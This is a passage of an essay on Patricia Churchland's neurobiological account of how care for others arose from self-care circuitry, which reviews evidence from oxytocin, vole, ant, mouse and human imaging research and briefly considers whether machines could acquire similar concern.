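# From Self-Care to Care for Others: The Neurobiological Account of Moral Concern and Its Use in Designing Machines

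## Churchland's account and the argument it makes

The neurobiological account of moral concern is the hypothesis that mammals came to care for one another when natural selection modified the brain systems that had long kept each animal fed, warm and safe, so that those systems also responded to the needs of its young. In some species, further changes extended this response to mates, kin and companions, and in humans this wider concern became part of the basis of ethics. The account's best-known defender is Patricia Churchland (born 1943), a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, who has argued since the 1980s that understanding the mind requires studying the brain. She set out the account in *Braintrust* (2011), developed it in *Conscience* (2019), and has presented it in many lectures.

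Churchland, in *Neurophilosophy and Moral Values*, an undated talk, starts from survival. Every nervous system has to steer its animal towards food, water and mates and away from predators, because an animal whose brain fails at this starves or is eaten. Selection has therefore favoured circuitry for looking after one's own body. Yet some animals also go hungry or risk injury for the sake of another, and this care for others needs explaining if brains evolved to keep their own bodies alive.

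Churchland rejects two explanations of where moral concern comes from. The first is the old idea that it comes from a god who lays down the law. She replies that millions of Confucians and Buddhists recognise no divine lawgiver and are as moral as anybody else. The second, which she attributes to the biologists Richard Dawkins and E. O. Wilson in her *Dorcas Cummings Lecture* (2014), is that people are selfish by temperament, so others must push or frighten them into morality. Against this view, Churchland (2024), in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, describes five wild male chimpanzees, observed by the primatologist Christophe Boesch, that each adopted an orphan and raised it to maturity. Nobody had coerced them, and genetic tests showed that none was the father. However, five cases cannot show how common such adoption is, and paternity is not the only kinship that might matter.

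### Self-care, the hypothalamus and two peptides

The account begins with self-care, which at its most basic is homeostasis, the regulation of internal states, such as temperature or energy, within the range a body needs to survive. When a mammal's temperature falls too low, its brain detects the fall and makes the animal shiver, narrows the blood vessels near its skin, and prompts it to look for somewhere warmer. Regulation therefore involves behaviour as well as changes inside the body.

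The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, do much of this work. Cells in the hypothalamus respond to temperature, to the saltiness of the blood and to hormones that reflect the body's energy stores. Its outputs reach the glands and the circuits for feeding, drinking, mating, fighting and flight. In *Patricia Churchland's science of morality*, a report on one of the lectures, Groeger says that Churchland traces both the monitoring of the body and the flight from predators to neurons in these two regions. "Self-care circuitry" is a convenient name for the brain systems, mainly in the brainstem and hypothalamus, that detect an animal's own needs and dangers and move it to act on them.

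Neurons in the hypothalamus also make oxytocin and vasopressin. Both are peptides, or short chains of amino acids. Each is nine amino acids long, and they differ in only two. In the bloodstream, oxytocin makes the womb contract during birth and the breasts release milk, while vasopressin makes the kidneys retain water. In the brain, both act as signals between neurons and influence social behaviour. A peptide's effect depends on its receptors, the proteins it binds to, and on which cells carry them. Two species can therefore have similar amounts of the same peptide and behave quite differently.

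Churchland traces both peptides to vasotocin, an older molecule that took on a new use in the mammalian brain. In the 2014 lecture, she gives the example of frogs, in which the older chemistry helps expel eggs and sperm. Biologists call this reuse of an existing structure for a new function co-option. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any dinosaur flew. Churchland's central proposal is that care for others is a co-option of self-care.

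### From warm blood to parental care

Churchland's evolutionary account begins with the food needs of warm-blooded animals. These animals appeared about 200 million years ago according to her 2024 essay, or about 250 million according to the date she accepted in a 2019 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. Because they generated their own body heat, they could move into colder areas and forage at night, while their cold-blooded competitors had to wait for the sun to warm them. But gram for gram, a warm-blooded animal needs about ten times as much food as a cold-blooded one. Churchland points out that a territory that supports many lizards may support only a few foxes.

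Under that pressure, animals that quickly learned where food was and how to get it had an advantage. Mammals evolved the neocortex, a layered sheet of neurons that covers the older parts of the brain and changes a great deal with experience. Learning on this scale takes physical growth, because neurons store what an animal has learned by adding branches and connections. By Churchland's figure, a human infant's brain forms about a million connections a second. A brain that will learn much after birth needs room for this growth, so it has to start out immature. Mammals therefore have few young, perhaps one to five at a time, whereas a turtle may lay a hundred eggs or more, and the young are slow to become independent.

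This creates the problem that parental care solves. A turtle buries her eggs and leaves, and some hatchlings survive alone, but a newborn mammal left alone dies. Its mother is close by, having just given birth, and mothers whose brains disposed them to stay had more surviving offspring than those who wandered off. Churchland (2020), in *2016 AAAS Induction*, an address to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes the change as a modification of self-survival mechanisms that extended "me" to "me-and-mine". A rat whose brain already moved her to secure her own food and safety now did the same for her pups. Separation from them became painful and reunion pleasant. In the 2014 lecture, Churchland adds that the hypothalamus was reorganised in step with the placenta, the temporary organ of pregnancy, and that the two coordinate their hormones. Birds evolved a similar arrangement about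 50 million years after the first mammals.

Churchland calls this story probable, which seems about right for some links but too strong for others. No early warm-blooded ancestor survives to be examined, and she concedes that nobody understands how the cortex evolved and became connected to the structures beneath it. The link between immature brains and devoted mothers is also weaker than it looks. Lambs stand and walk soon after birth, yet ewes bond with them strongly. Lambs need their mothers for milk at least as much as because their brains are unfinished. Churchland's own leading example is an experiment on sheep, in which oxytocin injected into the brain of a virgin female brought on maternal behaviour.

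The contrast with reptiles is also too sharp. In *Why Mammalian Brains are Geared Toward Kindness*, Churchland (2019) wrote that reptiles show no hint of self-sacrifice for those they are attached to. A few months earlier, she had told Carroll that alligators do care for their young, after a fashion, and that nobody knows whether this evolved separately. Care for offspring is therefore not unique to mammals and may predate them, even if the mammalian form is distinctive.

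These doubts weaken the account less than one might expect, because the evolutionary story answers only one of two questions about care. Biologists separate the reason a trait evolved (its ultimate explanation) from the way it works in the living animal (its proximate explanation). For example, a rat will carry a stray pup back to the nest. The ultimate explanation is that rats that did so left more descendants, who inherited the disposition. The proximate explanation is that the pup's cries and smell set off activity in the rat's brain that makes her fetch it. Both explanations can be true, and neither replaces the other. Even if warm blood had little to do with the origin of parental care, the circuits in the rat's brain would work in the same way.

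The same distinction answers a common objection, that parents care for their young "only" because the young carry their genes. Churchland grants the point about genes but rightly insists that the love and the sacrifice are still real. Shared genes explain why selection favoured devoted mothers, but a rat knows nothing about genes and so can't be caring for her pups in order to spread them. Whether she acts for the pup's sake or to stop a distressing noise is a separate, harder question about what goes on inside her.

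### The argument in six premises

Without the natural history, Churchland's argument has five premises. The sixth premise below goes beyond her books and extends the argument to machines.

1. Self-regulation embodies a first kind of value: for a creature that must keep its internal states within bounds, some outcomes are better than others.
2. In mammals, evolution modified the circuits of self-regulation so that they also responded to offspring.
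3. Oxytocin and vasopressin do much of the work of this extension.
4. Small further changes widened care to mates, kin and companions.
5. Care, together with learned norms, the ability to read other minds and the ability to solve social problems, yields morality.
6. If self-regulation gave rise to care in animals in this way, a machine that regulates an internal state of its own could acquire concern for others in a similar way.

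Premise 1 uses "value" in a thin sense that requires no judgement. *Morality and the Mammalian Brain* (Churchland, 2010), a Gifford Lecture at the University of Edinburgh, calls self-preservation values "values in the most elemental sense". *A Platform for Morality* (Churchland, 2010) treats valuing as a basic function of living creatures generally and reserves moral valuing for the highly social and intelligent ones. A thermostat also holds a temperature steady, but few people would say it has values. The obvious difference is that an animal has something at stake, because it dies if its regulation fails for long enough. Someone could still accept every fact about the hypothalamus and decline to call this regulation valuing, so the premise is partly a philosophical proposal about how to use the word.

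The argument depends most on the co-option claim in premise 2. In the Gifford Lecture, Churchland calls caring for others an adaptation of circuitry in the brainstem and limbic system (a group of structures involved in emotion and motivation). This is a claim about evolutionary descent, which is stronger than saying that a mother's care for her pup resembles her care for herself. It would be supported by evidence that the same cells or pathways serve an animal's own needs and those of its young, or that the parental pathways derive from the older self-care pathways. Finding the two kinds of circuits near each other in the hypothalamus would prove little, because that small region holds circuits for many different functions.

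Churchland's own example of the frogs suggests that parental care could have evolved more from mating and egg-laying than from hunger, thirst and fear, because a chemistry that once helped to expel eggs belongs to reproduction. She can accommodate this, since she lists the search for mates among the jobs of self-care circuitry. But the more the term "self-care" covers, the less informative it is to say that care for others came from it.

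Churchland came to the subject through premise 3. In the 2024 essay, she says that in 2007 she went to a talk at the Salk Institute by the neuroscientist Larry Young, who compared two kinds of vole. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and the males help with the young, whereas montane voles separate after mating. The prairie voles had far more oxytocin receptors in one part of the brain's reward system, the nucleus accumbens, and far more vasopressin receptors in another, the ventral pallidum. The difference in where the receptors were seemed to go with a difference in how the animals lived. She has since been fairly careful with the finding. She says oxytocin and vasopressin work alongside the brain's own opioids and cannabinoids, and in the 2016 address she warns that researchers know much less about oxytocin in humans, partly because it does not readily pass from the blood into the brain.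 Even if the two peptides proved to matter less than she thinks, care could still be a modification of self-care that depends mostly on other chemicals.

Churchland is cautious about premise 4, the widening of care. In the 2024 essay she writes that small changes in the distribution of receptors "may be all it takes". Ten years earlier she had left two possibilities open. General sociability might follow automatically once a species has bonds between mates, as the good feeling spills over, or it might need different receptors and different genes. Her own examples are evidence against spillover as the general route, since elephants, macaques and baboons live in groups and look after kin and friends, but none of them is monogamous.

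Premise 5 marks the difference between caring and moral concern. Caring means being moved by another individual's condition to protect or help them, with or without a norm, and a mother rat may well qualify. Moral concern is caring that is also governed by norms or judgements about how others ought to be treated. Premises 1 to 4 establish caring at most. Accordingly, Churchland (2015), in *The Neurobiological Platform for Moral Values*, treats caring as one of four interlocking brain processes on which morality depends, and in the 2016 address she describes the neurobiology as a platform "and only the platform". The argument would fail as an account of morality if morality turned out to depend only on the other three processes.

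Premise 6 is a conditional that carries over the uncertainty of the premises about value and co-option and adds some of its own. Natural selection modified the mammalian brain over millions of years, whereas a designer or a training process would have to make the corresponding change in a machine. The machine would have no oxytocin, so premise 3 could matter only through the function the peptides perform. If value requires something to be at stake for the system itself, then a program that keeps a number near a target, like the thermostat discussed earlier, may not meet that requirement, and it is an open question what would.

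### Where the ideas came from

Much of the argument is older than neuroscience. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), held that morality rests on sentiment more than on reason, and he gave a large role to sympathy, by which one person's feelings pass to another. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), thought we sympathize by imagining ourselves in the other person's place and feeling something of what we would feel there. Churchland places both, along with Aristotle, in a tradition that treats concern for others as a deep feature of human nature, and she contrasts this tradition with the search for rules without exceptions in Kant and the utilitarians. Hume and Smith described the psychology behind morality but could not explain how people came to have it.

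In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin conjectured that the pleasure animals take in company is an extension of the affection between parents and their young, and that this extension came about mainly through natural selection. His conjecture is an outline of premise 4, and it already puts offspring first. He also traced the moral sense to social instincts, acquired habits and reason, which Churchland takes over almost unchanged. As she remarks, he had almost no knowledge of the brain to work with.

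In slides for a lecture, Churchland (2017) credits the idea of an expansion from "me" to "mine" to three twentieth-century brain scientists, Paul MacLean, Barry Keverne and Jaak Panksepp. MacLean, an American neuroscientist, listed what was new in mammals: nursing and parental care, play, the cry of separated young, and attachment between mates. He summed up mammalian evolution as the development of "a family way of life". Keverne studied the hormones and brain changes behind maternal bonding, and a paper of his that Churchland cites in 2015 connects the bond between mother and infant with the evolution of mammalian social relationships in general. Panksepp studied emotional systems deep in the mammalian brain and argued that the distress of separation grew out of older circuits for physical pain. He comes closest of all these predecessors to premise 2, because he proposed a specific old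 system and a specific new use for it.

After *Braintrust*, the psychologist Stephanie Preston proposed a parallel account. In *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care* (2013), she argued that the human urge to rush to a stranger's aid derives from the mechanism by which rodent mothers retrieve their pups. Her account can be tested in people. If helping descends from retrieval, people should help most readily when the victim is helpless and in immediate need, like a pup outside the nest, and when the helper knows what to do.

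In 2011, Churchland mainly brought existing ideas together. She combined the vole research with the account of warm blood and food, placed both in the tradition of Hume and Darwin, and argued from them that values come before rules. The Gifford Lectures site summarises the thesis of *Braintrust* as the claim that morality originates in the neurobiology of attachment and bonding. This did not explain how a mammal that bonds becomes a person with scruples, a question *Conscience* addresses. CARTA's *Conscience* reports the 2019 book's formula as "Attachment begets caring; caring begets conscience". The second step depends on the reward system, the circuits by which pleasant and unpleasant outcomes shape later behaviour. A child who feels attached to others enjoys their approval and suffers from their disapproval, and so gradually takes on the group's norms until breaking them feels wrong even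 when no one is watching. Churchland (2019), in *The Nature of Moral Motivation*, admitted that neuroscience did not yet have much of an answer to how attachment, reward and knowledge of norms combine in an actual decision, such as when to tell a lie.

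## What it means to extend self-care to another

A mouse keeps its core temperature close to 37°C. Sensors around its body send signals to the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. The preoptic area relays these signals through a neighbouring region to the brainstem, which makes brown fat burn fuel for heat. The mouse also builds nests, moves about and huddles with other mice. According to *Oxytocin neurons signal state-dependent transitions from rest to thermogenesis and behavioral arousal* (Vandendoren, Landen and colleagues, 2025), its temperature normally varies by only 0.5 to 1°C, and a deviation of more than 2°C can be harmful.

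Churchland holds that circuitry like this has the value of self-concern built into it. A thermostat also regulates temperature, but it keeps a room warm for the people in it, whereas a mouse's regulation keeps alive the body that does the regulating, including the neurons that detect the cold. The mouse also has to weigh its needs against one another, as when it leaves a warm nest to look for food. Self-maintenance and these trade-offs make "value" a reasonable word for what the mouse has. Engineers can build trade-offs into a machine quite easily, but self-maintenance is harder.

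This defence of premise 1 creates a problem for premise 2, the claim that evolution modified self-regulation to respond to offspring. If warmth is a value for a mother because her own survival depends on it, then her pup's warmth is not a value for her in the same sense, since she will survive even if the pup freezes. Something has to connect the pup's condition to what already matters to her. Churchland calls that connection an extension of self-care, and "extension" can mean three different claims.

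### Three readings of "extension"

Churchland gives an example that includes all three. A rat pup falls out of the nest and squeals, and its mother fetches it. Speaking as the mother, Churchland says it is "as though my sense of myself" had extended to the babies, so that their squeals cause the mother pain.

The evolutionary reading is that the circuit that makes the rat fetch her pup descends from circuits that once served only her own upkeep. The functional reading is that the pup's squeal sets off her own pain or alarm, and getting the pup back brings relief. The representational reading is that her brain's model of "me" has widened to "me and mine", so that a threat to the pup registers as a threat to her.

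Each of these readings could be true while the other two are false. If the neurons behind retrieval descend from feeding neurons, but the squeal simply attracts the mother as the smell of food would, then the evolutionary reading is right, though she feels no pain and doesn't confuse the pup with herself. If the squeal is unpleasant and she fetches the pup to stop it, using a circuit that evolved from mating behaviour, then only the functional reading is true. Finally, her brain might learn during nursing to treat the pup as part of her body, and she might then draw it back into the nest as calmly as she draws in her own tail. Her sense of self would have widened without any distress or a circuit inherited for the purpose.

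The three readings also need different evidence. For the evolutionary reading, recordings from a single species aren't enough. Biologists have to compare species and show that molecules or cells with a parental role in one lineage serve feeding, warmth or defence in relatives that give no care. If the functional reading is right, the same neurons should respond to a mother's own injury and to her pup's cry, and blocking that response should stop her from rescuing the pup. For the representational reading, researchers would have to show that brain activity for danger to oneself resembles activity for danger to a loved one more closely than activity for danger to a stranger. They would then have to rule out the possibility that people simply get more upset about those they love.

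### Whether parental circuits came from self-maintenance

A parent that feeds its young has to look for food without eating all that it finds. It also has to refrain from eating the young, which are themselves a nearby source of food. Fischer and O'Connell (2017), in *Modification of feeding circuits in the evolution of social behavior*, argue that these behaviors evolved repeatedly in unrelated animals through changes to the circuits for feeding. Much of their evidence concerns neuropeptide Y (NPY), a brain peptide that stimulates appetite in every major group of vertebrates. Insects have a related peptide, neuropeptide F (NPF).

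Ring dove parents, for example, both regurgitate "crop milk" for their chicks. While they do so, they forage more and have more NPY activity in the hypothalamus than doves that are not breeding. Lactating rats show the same rise, and it depends on the pups' suckling. But a mother who eats more because she is making milk is maintaining her own energy balance under a heavier load, which is ordinary homeostasis. Fischer and O'Connell also review experiments that separate the extra appetite from parental care. Destroying one set of appetite neurons in lactating rats stopped the extra eating but left nursing and milk production intact. Doves with damage to the preoptic area stopped feeding their chicks but kept the extra appetite. One result does point to a shared mechanism. When researchers reduced a receptor for NPY in the hypothalamus of lactating rats, the rats both ate less and built poorer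 nests.

Cases where a parent must hold back from eating are more informative. Some cichlid fish carry their young in their mouths for weeks without feeding, and brooding females have more of one NPY receptor in the brain than females that are merely short of food, so hunger alone cannot explain the difference. In burying beetles, which feed their larvae predigested carrion, the gene for the NPF receptor becomes less active in both parents while they are caring for young. These are correlations, and they could arise either because appetite circuits produce care or because care alters appetite.

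*Ancient feeding-related neuropeptides regulate alloparenting in ants* (Paul, Kay and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger test in the clonal raider ant, whose workers are genetically identical within a colony. Young workers nurse the larvae and older ones forage. The researchers put single ants in narrow corridors, each with one larva, and filmed them for five hours. They then soaked ants in solutions of 61 neuropeptides, without deciding in advance which ones would matter. Twenty-four seemed to change the time an ant spent with its larva. The team retested the best 12 with purer solutions, and only two still had an effect. NPF, which promotes feeding in solitary insects, increased contact with the larva, and allatostatin A, which suppresses feeding in those insects, decreased it.

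Injecting NPF into the heads of young ants made them spend more of the early part of the test in contact with the larva, and suppressing the NPF gene made them spend less. Allatostatin A had the opposite effects. Ants that had gone eight days without food had more NPF and less allatostatin A in parts of the brain, and they spent more time with larvae than fed ants did. None of them ate a larva. So a signal that still rises with an ant's own hunger also drives it to attend to another ant's young. This is among the closest observations so far of self-care turning into care for others. However, an earlier, cruder screen had suggested the opposite effect for NPF, and the team had to repeat the later test to be sure. The test corridor also contained no food, so the experiment could not show whether the ants would have fed the larvae.

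Hunger increases care in this ant but suppresses it in mice. Paul and colleagues point out that virgin female mice usually look after pups but attack them when hungry, because NPY inhibits care-promoting neurons in the medial preoptic area (MPOA), a part of the hypothalamus that the mammals studied so far need for parental behaviour. One can read both effects as co-option of the same old signal, working in opposite directions. In the mouse, though, the inhibition looks more like a way to stop a starving female from using energy on young she cannot support, which makes it poor evidence about how the care circuit originated.

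Oxytocin and vasopressin have a similar history. Churchland traces them to vasotocin, but *Comparative and Evolutionary Physiology of Vasopressin/Oxytocin-Type Neuropeptide Signaling in Invertebrates* (Odekunle and Elphick, 2020) places the family's origin long before the vertebrates, in the common ancestor of nearly all animals with a left and a right side. Invertebrates typically have one such peptide, and its most common roles are in reproduction, feeding, and salt and water balance. A gene duplication in an ancestor of the jawed vertebrates later produced the two that mammals have. *Ancient role of vasopressin/oxytocin-type neuropeptides as regulators of feeding* (Odekunle, Semmens and colleagues, 2019) reports that the peptide triggers feeding in starfish, whereas oxytocin in the rat brain reduces it.

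These older functions fit the idea that a chemistry that maintained the body later acquired social uses. But they include reproduction as well as self-maintenance, so they do not show that the chemistry began with self-maintenance. Some animals also provide devoted care without it. Honeybees have lost this signalling system altogether, yet young workers spend their first two or three weeks feeding larvae.

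According to the allostatic theory, oxytocin still regulates the body in mammals. Allostasis is regulation by predicting the body's needs and shifting its targets in advance, as when the heart speeds up before a race. On this view, oxytocin helps an animal sense, learn, predict and respond to change, and social life is one important source of change. *Changes in peripheral oxytocin and vasopressin* describes a test by Quintana and colleagues, who compared the oxytocin receptor gene's activity across the human brain with maps from more than 14,000 brain-imaging studies. Out of more than 20,000 genes, the receptor gene was among the ten or so whose activity best matched the maps for anticipation, appetite and aversion. This correlation doesn't show what oxytocin does in any of those states.

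The mouse experiments by Vandendoren and colleagues provide more direct evidence. The researchers expected oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus to respond when mice warmed one another by huddling. They recorded from eight mice, alone and in pairs, and found bursts of activity in both situations, mostly while the animals were resting and shortly before they warmed up and became active. The bursts were somewhat more frequent in pairs. When the researchers stimulated the neurons in cool, resting mice, the mice produced heat and then became active. Other groups have recorded similar bursts in mothers during nursing and contact with pups. So one population of neurons in a living mammal takes part both in the animal's own temperature control and in its contact with young, which is the kind of evidence that premise 2 needs. However, another transmitter from the same neurons, rather than oxytocin,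 may cause the warming. A huddling mouse also keeps itself warm, so the results can be explained without assuming that it cares about its neighbour.

A comparison across vertebrates further complicates the evolutionary reading. *Parental Brain Through Time* (Kuroda, Fukumitsu and colleagues) estimates that about 30% of bony fish species give some parental care, along with 25% of amphibians, 10% of reptiles and 97% of birds. Care evolved many times in these groups but seems to have evolved only once in mammals, since every mammal species feeds its young on milk. Churchland's account is therefore hard to test within mammals, because there is no second origin to compare with the first. The repeated origins in other groups are more useful. Researchers have found signs that the preoptic area is involved in parental care in doves, turkeys, poison frogs and fish, so the evolution of care seems to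 have involved the same part of the brain repeatedly.

However, that part of the brain may not have controlled feeding before it controlled parenting. Kuroda and colleagues note that among fish the caregiver is often the male, who guards the eggs as an extension of guarding his territory. In mice, the part of the MPOA needed for care is active during male sexual behaviour. Damage to it stops both sexes from retrieving pups and provokes attacks on pups, but does not affect feeding, movement or female mating. They therefore propose that the mammalian circuit derives from preoptic neurons that controlled reproductive behaviour, and that the mother's state of nourishment came to regulate it later, when warm-blooded ancestors had to balance milk production against their own needs. This would explain why NPY inhibits care in mice. It also conflicts with the order of events in Churchland's account,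 because Kuroda and colleagues place extensive maternal care, including keeping eggs moist, in the Carboniferous, which ended about 50 million years before the earliest date she gives for warm blood.

Their proposal is also a working hypothesis. Two circuits can share an ancestor and still be separable by lesions hundreds of millions of years later, so the lesion results do not rule out an origin in feeding. To decide between the hypotheses, biologists would need to compare the cell types of the preoptic area in closely related fish or frogs with and without parental care. For now, the comparative evidence supports the claim that parental care reuses older systems for regulating the body and reproducing, but it does not show that the core of the mammalian circuit came from systems for hunger, cold or pain.

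### Whether another's distress hurts

In Churchland's account, a mother rat feels pain when she hears her pup and when she is separated from it. The idea that separation literally draws on the pain system comes mainly from Panksepp. In 1978 he and his colleagues reported that low doses of morphine made isolated puppies cry less. Because morphine is a painkiller, this suggests that loneliness may be a kind of pain. But opioids are also part of the brain's system for pleasure and comfort, so the morphine could also have quieted the puppies by replacing the comfort of company.

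Brain imaging seemed to extend the idea to people. In 2003 Naomi Eisenberger and her colleagues scanned 13 volunteers while they played Cyberball, a computer game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. Exclusion increased activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region already linked to the unpleasantness of pain, and the increase was larger in people who reported more distress. Kross and colleagues (2011) used a harsher stimulus in *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain*. They asked people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up to look at a photograph of their former partner and think about the rejection. This time, activity also increased in regions that process the bodily sensation of pain.

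Stephanie and John Cacioppo, however, pooled the imaging studies of rejection and found no clear evidence of activity in the cingulate region or the wider pain network, even when people relived rejection by a romantic partner, according to Neuroscience News. They also suspected that being left out of a virtual ball game by strangers may not cause much pain.

A deeper problem was that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue, each holding a great many neurons, so two experiences can raise activity in the same cubes while relying on different neurons. Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014), in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, therefore looked at the pattern of activity across many cubes. Their 60 participants felt painful heat or harmless warmth on some trials, and on others saw a photograph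 of a former partner or a close friend. The researchers trained one computer program to tell pain from warmth and another to tell the former partner from the friend. When tested on people whose scans were not used in training, the first program was right 92% of the time and the second 80%, but neither did better than chance at detecting the other's target experience, pain or rejection. The two patterns were unrelated even inside the cingulate region at the centre of the debate.

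Ethan Kross and Tor Wager worked on both this study and the 2011 one, and Discover's *Social Pain, Physical Pain* credits the team with changing its mind. The result is strong evidence against the claim that rejection and burning heat produce the same state in the human brain. Woo and colleagues went further and concluded that rejection does not co-opt pain circuitry, which is true only if "co-opt" describes what the brain does now. A system for social distress could have branched off from the pain system long ago and developed its own patterns, just as the bones of the mammalian middle ear evolved from the reptilian jaw but are no longer used for chewing. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Panksepp's claim about ancestry, although the imaging studies that seemed to confirm it now provide much less support.

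An animal study found the overlap that the human scans could not establish. Wee, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Social isolation modulates appetite and avoidance behavior via a common oxytocinergic circuit*, studied larval zebrafish, whose brains are small and transparent enough for researchers to watch individual cells. Isolation activated oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus that also respond to harmful stimuli, and chemical traces of other fish changed the neurons' activity. In these fish, social distress and bodily threat share a circuit that also affects appetite. This is awkward support for Churchland, though, because zebrafish scatter their eggs and leave them, so the link between company and pain cannot have arisen as a modification for looking after offspring. It may instead have already existed when parental care evolved, and been available for further use.

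This evidence leaves a gap between an animal's own suffering and its concern for another's. A puppy crying alone, a person left out of a game and an isolated fish are all suffering themselves, whereas the mother rat is safe in the nest and her pup is in trouble. An account of why separation is unpleasant could explain why she wants the pup back, but it would not show that the pup's cold or fear matters to her.

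Two human studies come closer to her position. In *Exploring the neural basis for paternal protection*, expectant fathers watched videos of infants in danger and in neutral situations, with the infant representing either their own child or an unknown one. Danger increased activity across many brain regions, including the insula and the anterior cingulate. In three areas, the increase was larger when the infant represented their own child. The researchers did not compare this response with the men's reaction to their own pain, so it could be alarm, attention or tenderness.

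In *Neural defensive circuits underlie helping under threat in humans*, 49 participants in a brain scanner decided whether to help another person avoid electric shocks at the risk of receiving some themselves. The researchers compared brain activity with each participant's ratings of the other person's distress and of the threat to themselves. In the amygdala and insula, regions involved in responding to danger, activity that tracked the threat to oneself predicted helping, but activity that tracked the other's distress did not. This result fits the functional reading, which expects an animal's own defences to drive a rescue, better than the view that sympathy drives helping. But because the helpers were risking shocks, their sense of threat may have come entirely from the danger to themselves and not from the other person's plight.

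The functional reading remains plausible in its broad form, which holds that danger to another can engage systems that deal with danger to oneself. The narrower version holds that a child's cry causes a parent something like bodily pain and that rescuing the child relieves it. No one has yet demonstrated this directly in a parent.

### Whether "me" widens to "me and mine"

The most relevant experiment for the representational reading is *Familiarity promotes the blurring of self and other* (2013), by Lane Beckes, James Coan and Karen Hasselmo. They scanned the brains of 22 young adults while threatening mild electric shocks to the participant, a friend or a stranger. In the anterior insula, the putamen and the supramarginal gyrus, people who reacted strongly to a threat to themselves also reacted strongly to a threat to their friend. Participants' reactions to a threat to themselves did not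 correlate with their reactions to a threat to the stranger. Beckes and his colleagues suggest that growing overlap between self and other may be a defining feature of human bonds.

The finding fits Churchland's phrase "me and mine", but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The correlation shows only that people who react more strongly to one threat also tend to react more strongly to the other. Someone who dreads electric shocks will probably dread them for a friend as well, and may feel rather little for a stranger, while still knowing exactly who is about to receive the shock. The study is also small. With 22 people, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.76, so differences between the friend and the stranger are hard to measure precisely. Activity in the same region also need not carry the same information, as Woo and colleagues showed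 for the pain studies. Nobody has shown that a program trained on patterns for "danger to me" would recognise "danger to my friend" and miss "danger to a stranger".

Other research finds that people still distinguish themselves from others. *Self-face and emotional faces* reviews recordings of electrical activity from the scalp while people looked at photographs of their own face and of the person who mattered most to them, often a partner or close friend. The brain's responses to the two faces still differed. In *People represent their own mental states more distinctly than those of others*, two scanning experiments found that the brain distinguishes more sharply among one's own states, such as different moods, than among the states of other people. In a third experiment, participants rated how similar pairs of states were in themselves, in someone close and in someone distant. They drew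 finer distinctions for themselves than for the distant person, but the ratings for the close person did not differ reliably from either. These findings allow for a partial blurring between oneself and people one is close to, but not a merger.

A complete merger of self and other would prevent a parent from caring for her young. If a mother rat could not tell her pup's hunger from her own, she would respond to it by eating. To help, she has to nurse, which uses her energy, so her brain must track whose need it is and still make her act on it. Similarly, a warm mother must go to a chilled pup instead of staying where she is comfortable. Care requires a separate record of the pup's condition that influences the mother's decisions. Churchland's "me and mine" describes the mother's behavior well, but taken literally as a claim about her model of herself, it is the least supported of the three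 readings.

The evolutionary reading has the strongest support, provided that "self-care" covers reproduction and defending a territory as well as food and warmth. Experiments in ants show an old hunger signal driving care, and the same brain region is involved in parental care in animals from frogs to mice. But this reading explains the least about the rat in the example, because two mothers could inherit the same circuit from the same ancestors, yet one might feel distress as she fetches her pup and the other pleasure. To find out what the pup's squeal triggers in the mother, researchers have to record from the neurons involved and switch them on and off.

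## How mammalian brains produce care for offspring

Neuroscientists can now switch one type of neuron on or off in a mouse while it moves about. They use a virus to carry the gene for a light-sensitive protein into those neurons, then shine light on them through an optical fibre in the brain. With other tools they can kill a chosen type of cell or watch its activity from moment to moment. Laboratory mice suit this work because they treat pups in different ways. Mothers and fathers look after them, virgin females look after them or ignore them, and virgin males usually attack them.

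Most of these experiments centre on the MPOA. Damage there stops female rats, like mice, from retrieving pups. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reports that it also stops them from grooming pups and building nests.

### How hormones and pups prepare the circuit

A mouse's brain starts to change during pregnancy. Progesterone and oestradiol, the main oestrogen, rise in her blood, then fall sharply around birth. *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain* (Feller, McGinity and Cafferty, 2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Numan and his colleagues implanted oestradiol in the medial preoptic area (MPOA) of female rats that had never had young. These rats began to mother pups sooner than rats given a cholesterol implant in the same place or oestradiol elsewhere in the brain.

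Johannes Kohl's laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London has worked out part of what pregnancy hormones do in the medial preoptic area of mice, where they act on neurons that make the peptide galanin. Oestradiol makes these neurons fire less at rest but makes them easier to excite, while progesterone makes them grow more dendritic spines, which receive signals from other neurons. The neurons then respond more strongly to pups. When the researchers removed the receptor for either hormone from these neurons, pregnancy no longer made the mice more parental.

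Care can also begin without pregnancy. Virgin females without ovaries, or without a pituitary gland, start to look after pups after meeting them repeatedly. Hormones also matter less once care has begun. According to Feller and colleagues, rats that lost their ovaries within a day of giving birth licked and groomed their pups less, but rats that lost them two or three days after birth went on mothering. Oxytocin likewise does more to start care than to sustain it. Hormones seem to lower the threshold for activating an existing circuit.

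Pups then have to activate that circuit. A female that loses one sense still mothers fairly normally, but one that loses two or more does badly, so she must combine several kinds of signal. Cries and smells help her find a pup at a distance, and she relies on touch and chemical contact close up. The cries are too high-pitched for humans to hear. One pathway carries signals about them to oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus, and another to the lateral habenula, a small region involved in responses to unpleasant events.

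Churchland suggests that a pup's squeal hurts its mother. Jamieson and Kohl report that in female mice the cries activate habenula neurons that encode negative feeling, and that these neurons are also active when the females retrieve pups. Damage to the habenula disrupts retrieval in new mothers. These findings fit the functional reading of "extension", according to which the female fetches the pup partly to relieve her own distress. However, as virgin females gain experience of pups, the pathway that makes pups unpleasant to them weakens, even as their care improves. Relief from an unpleasant noise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason an experienced female fetches a pup.

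### What the galanin neurons do

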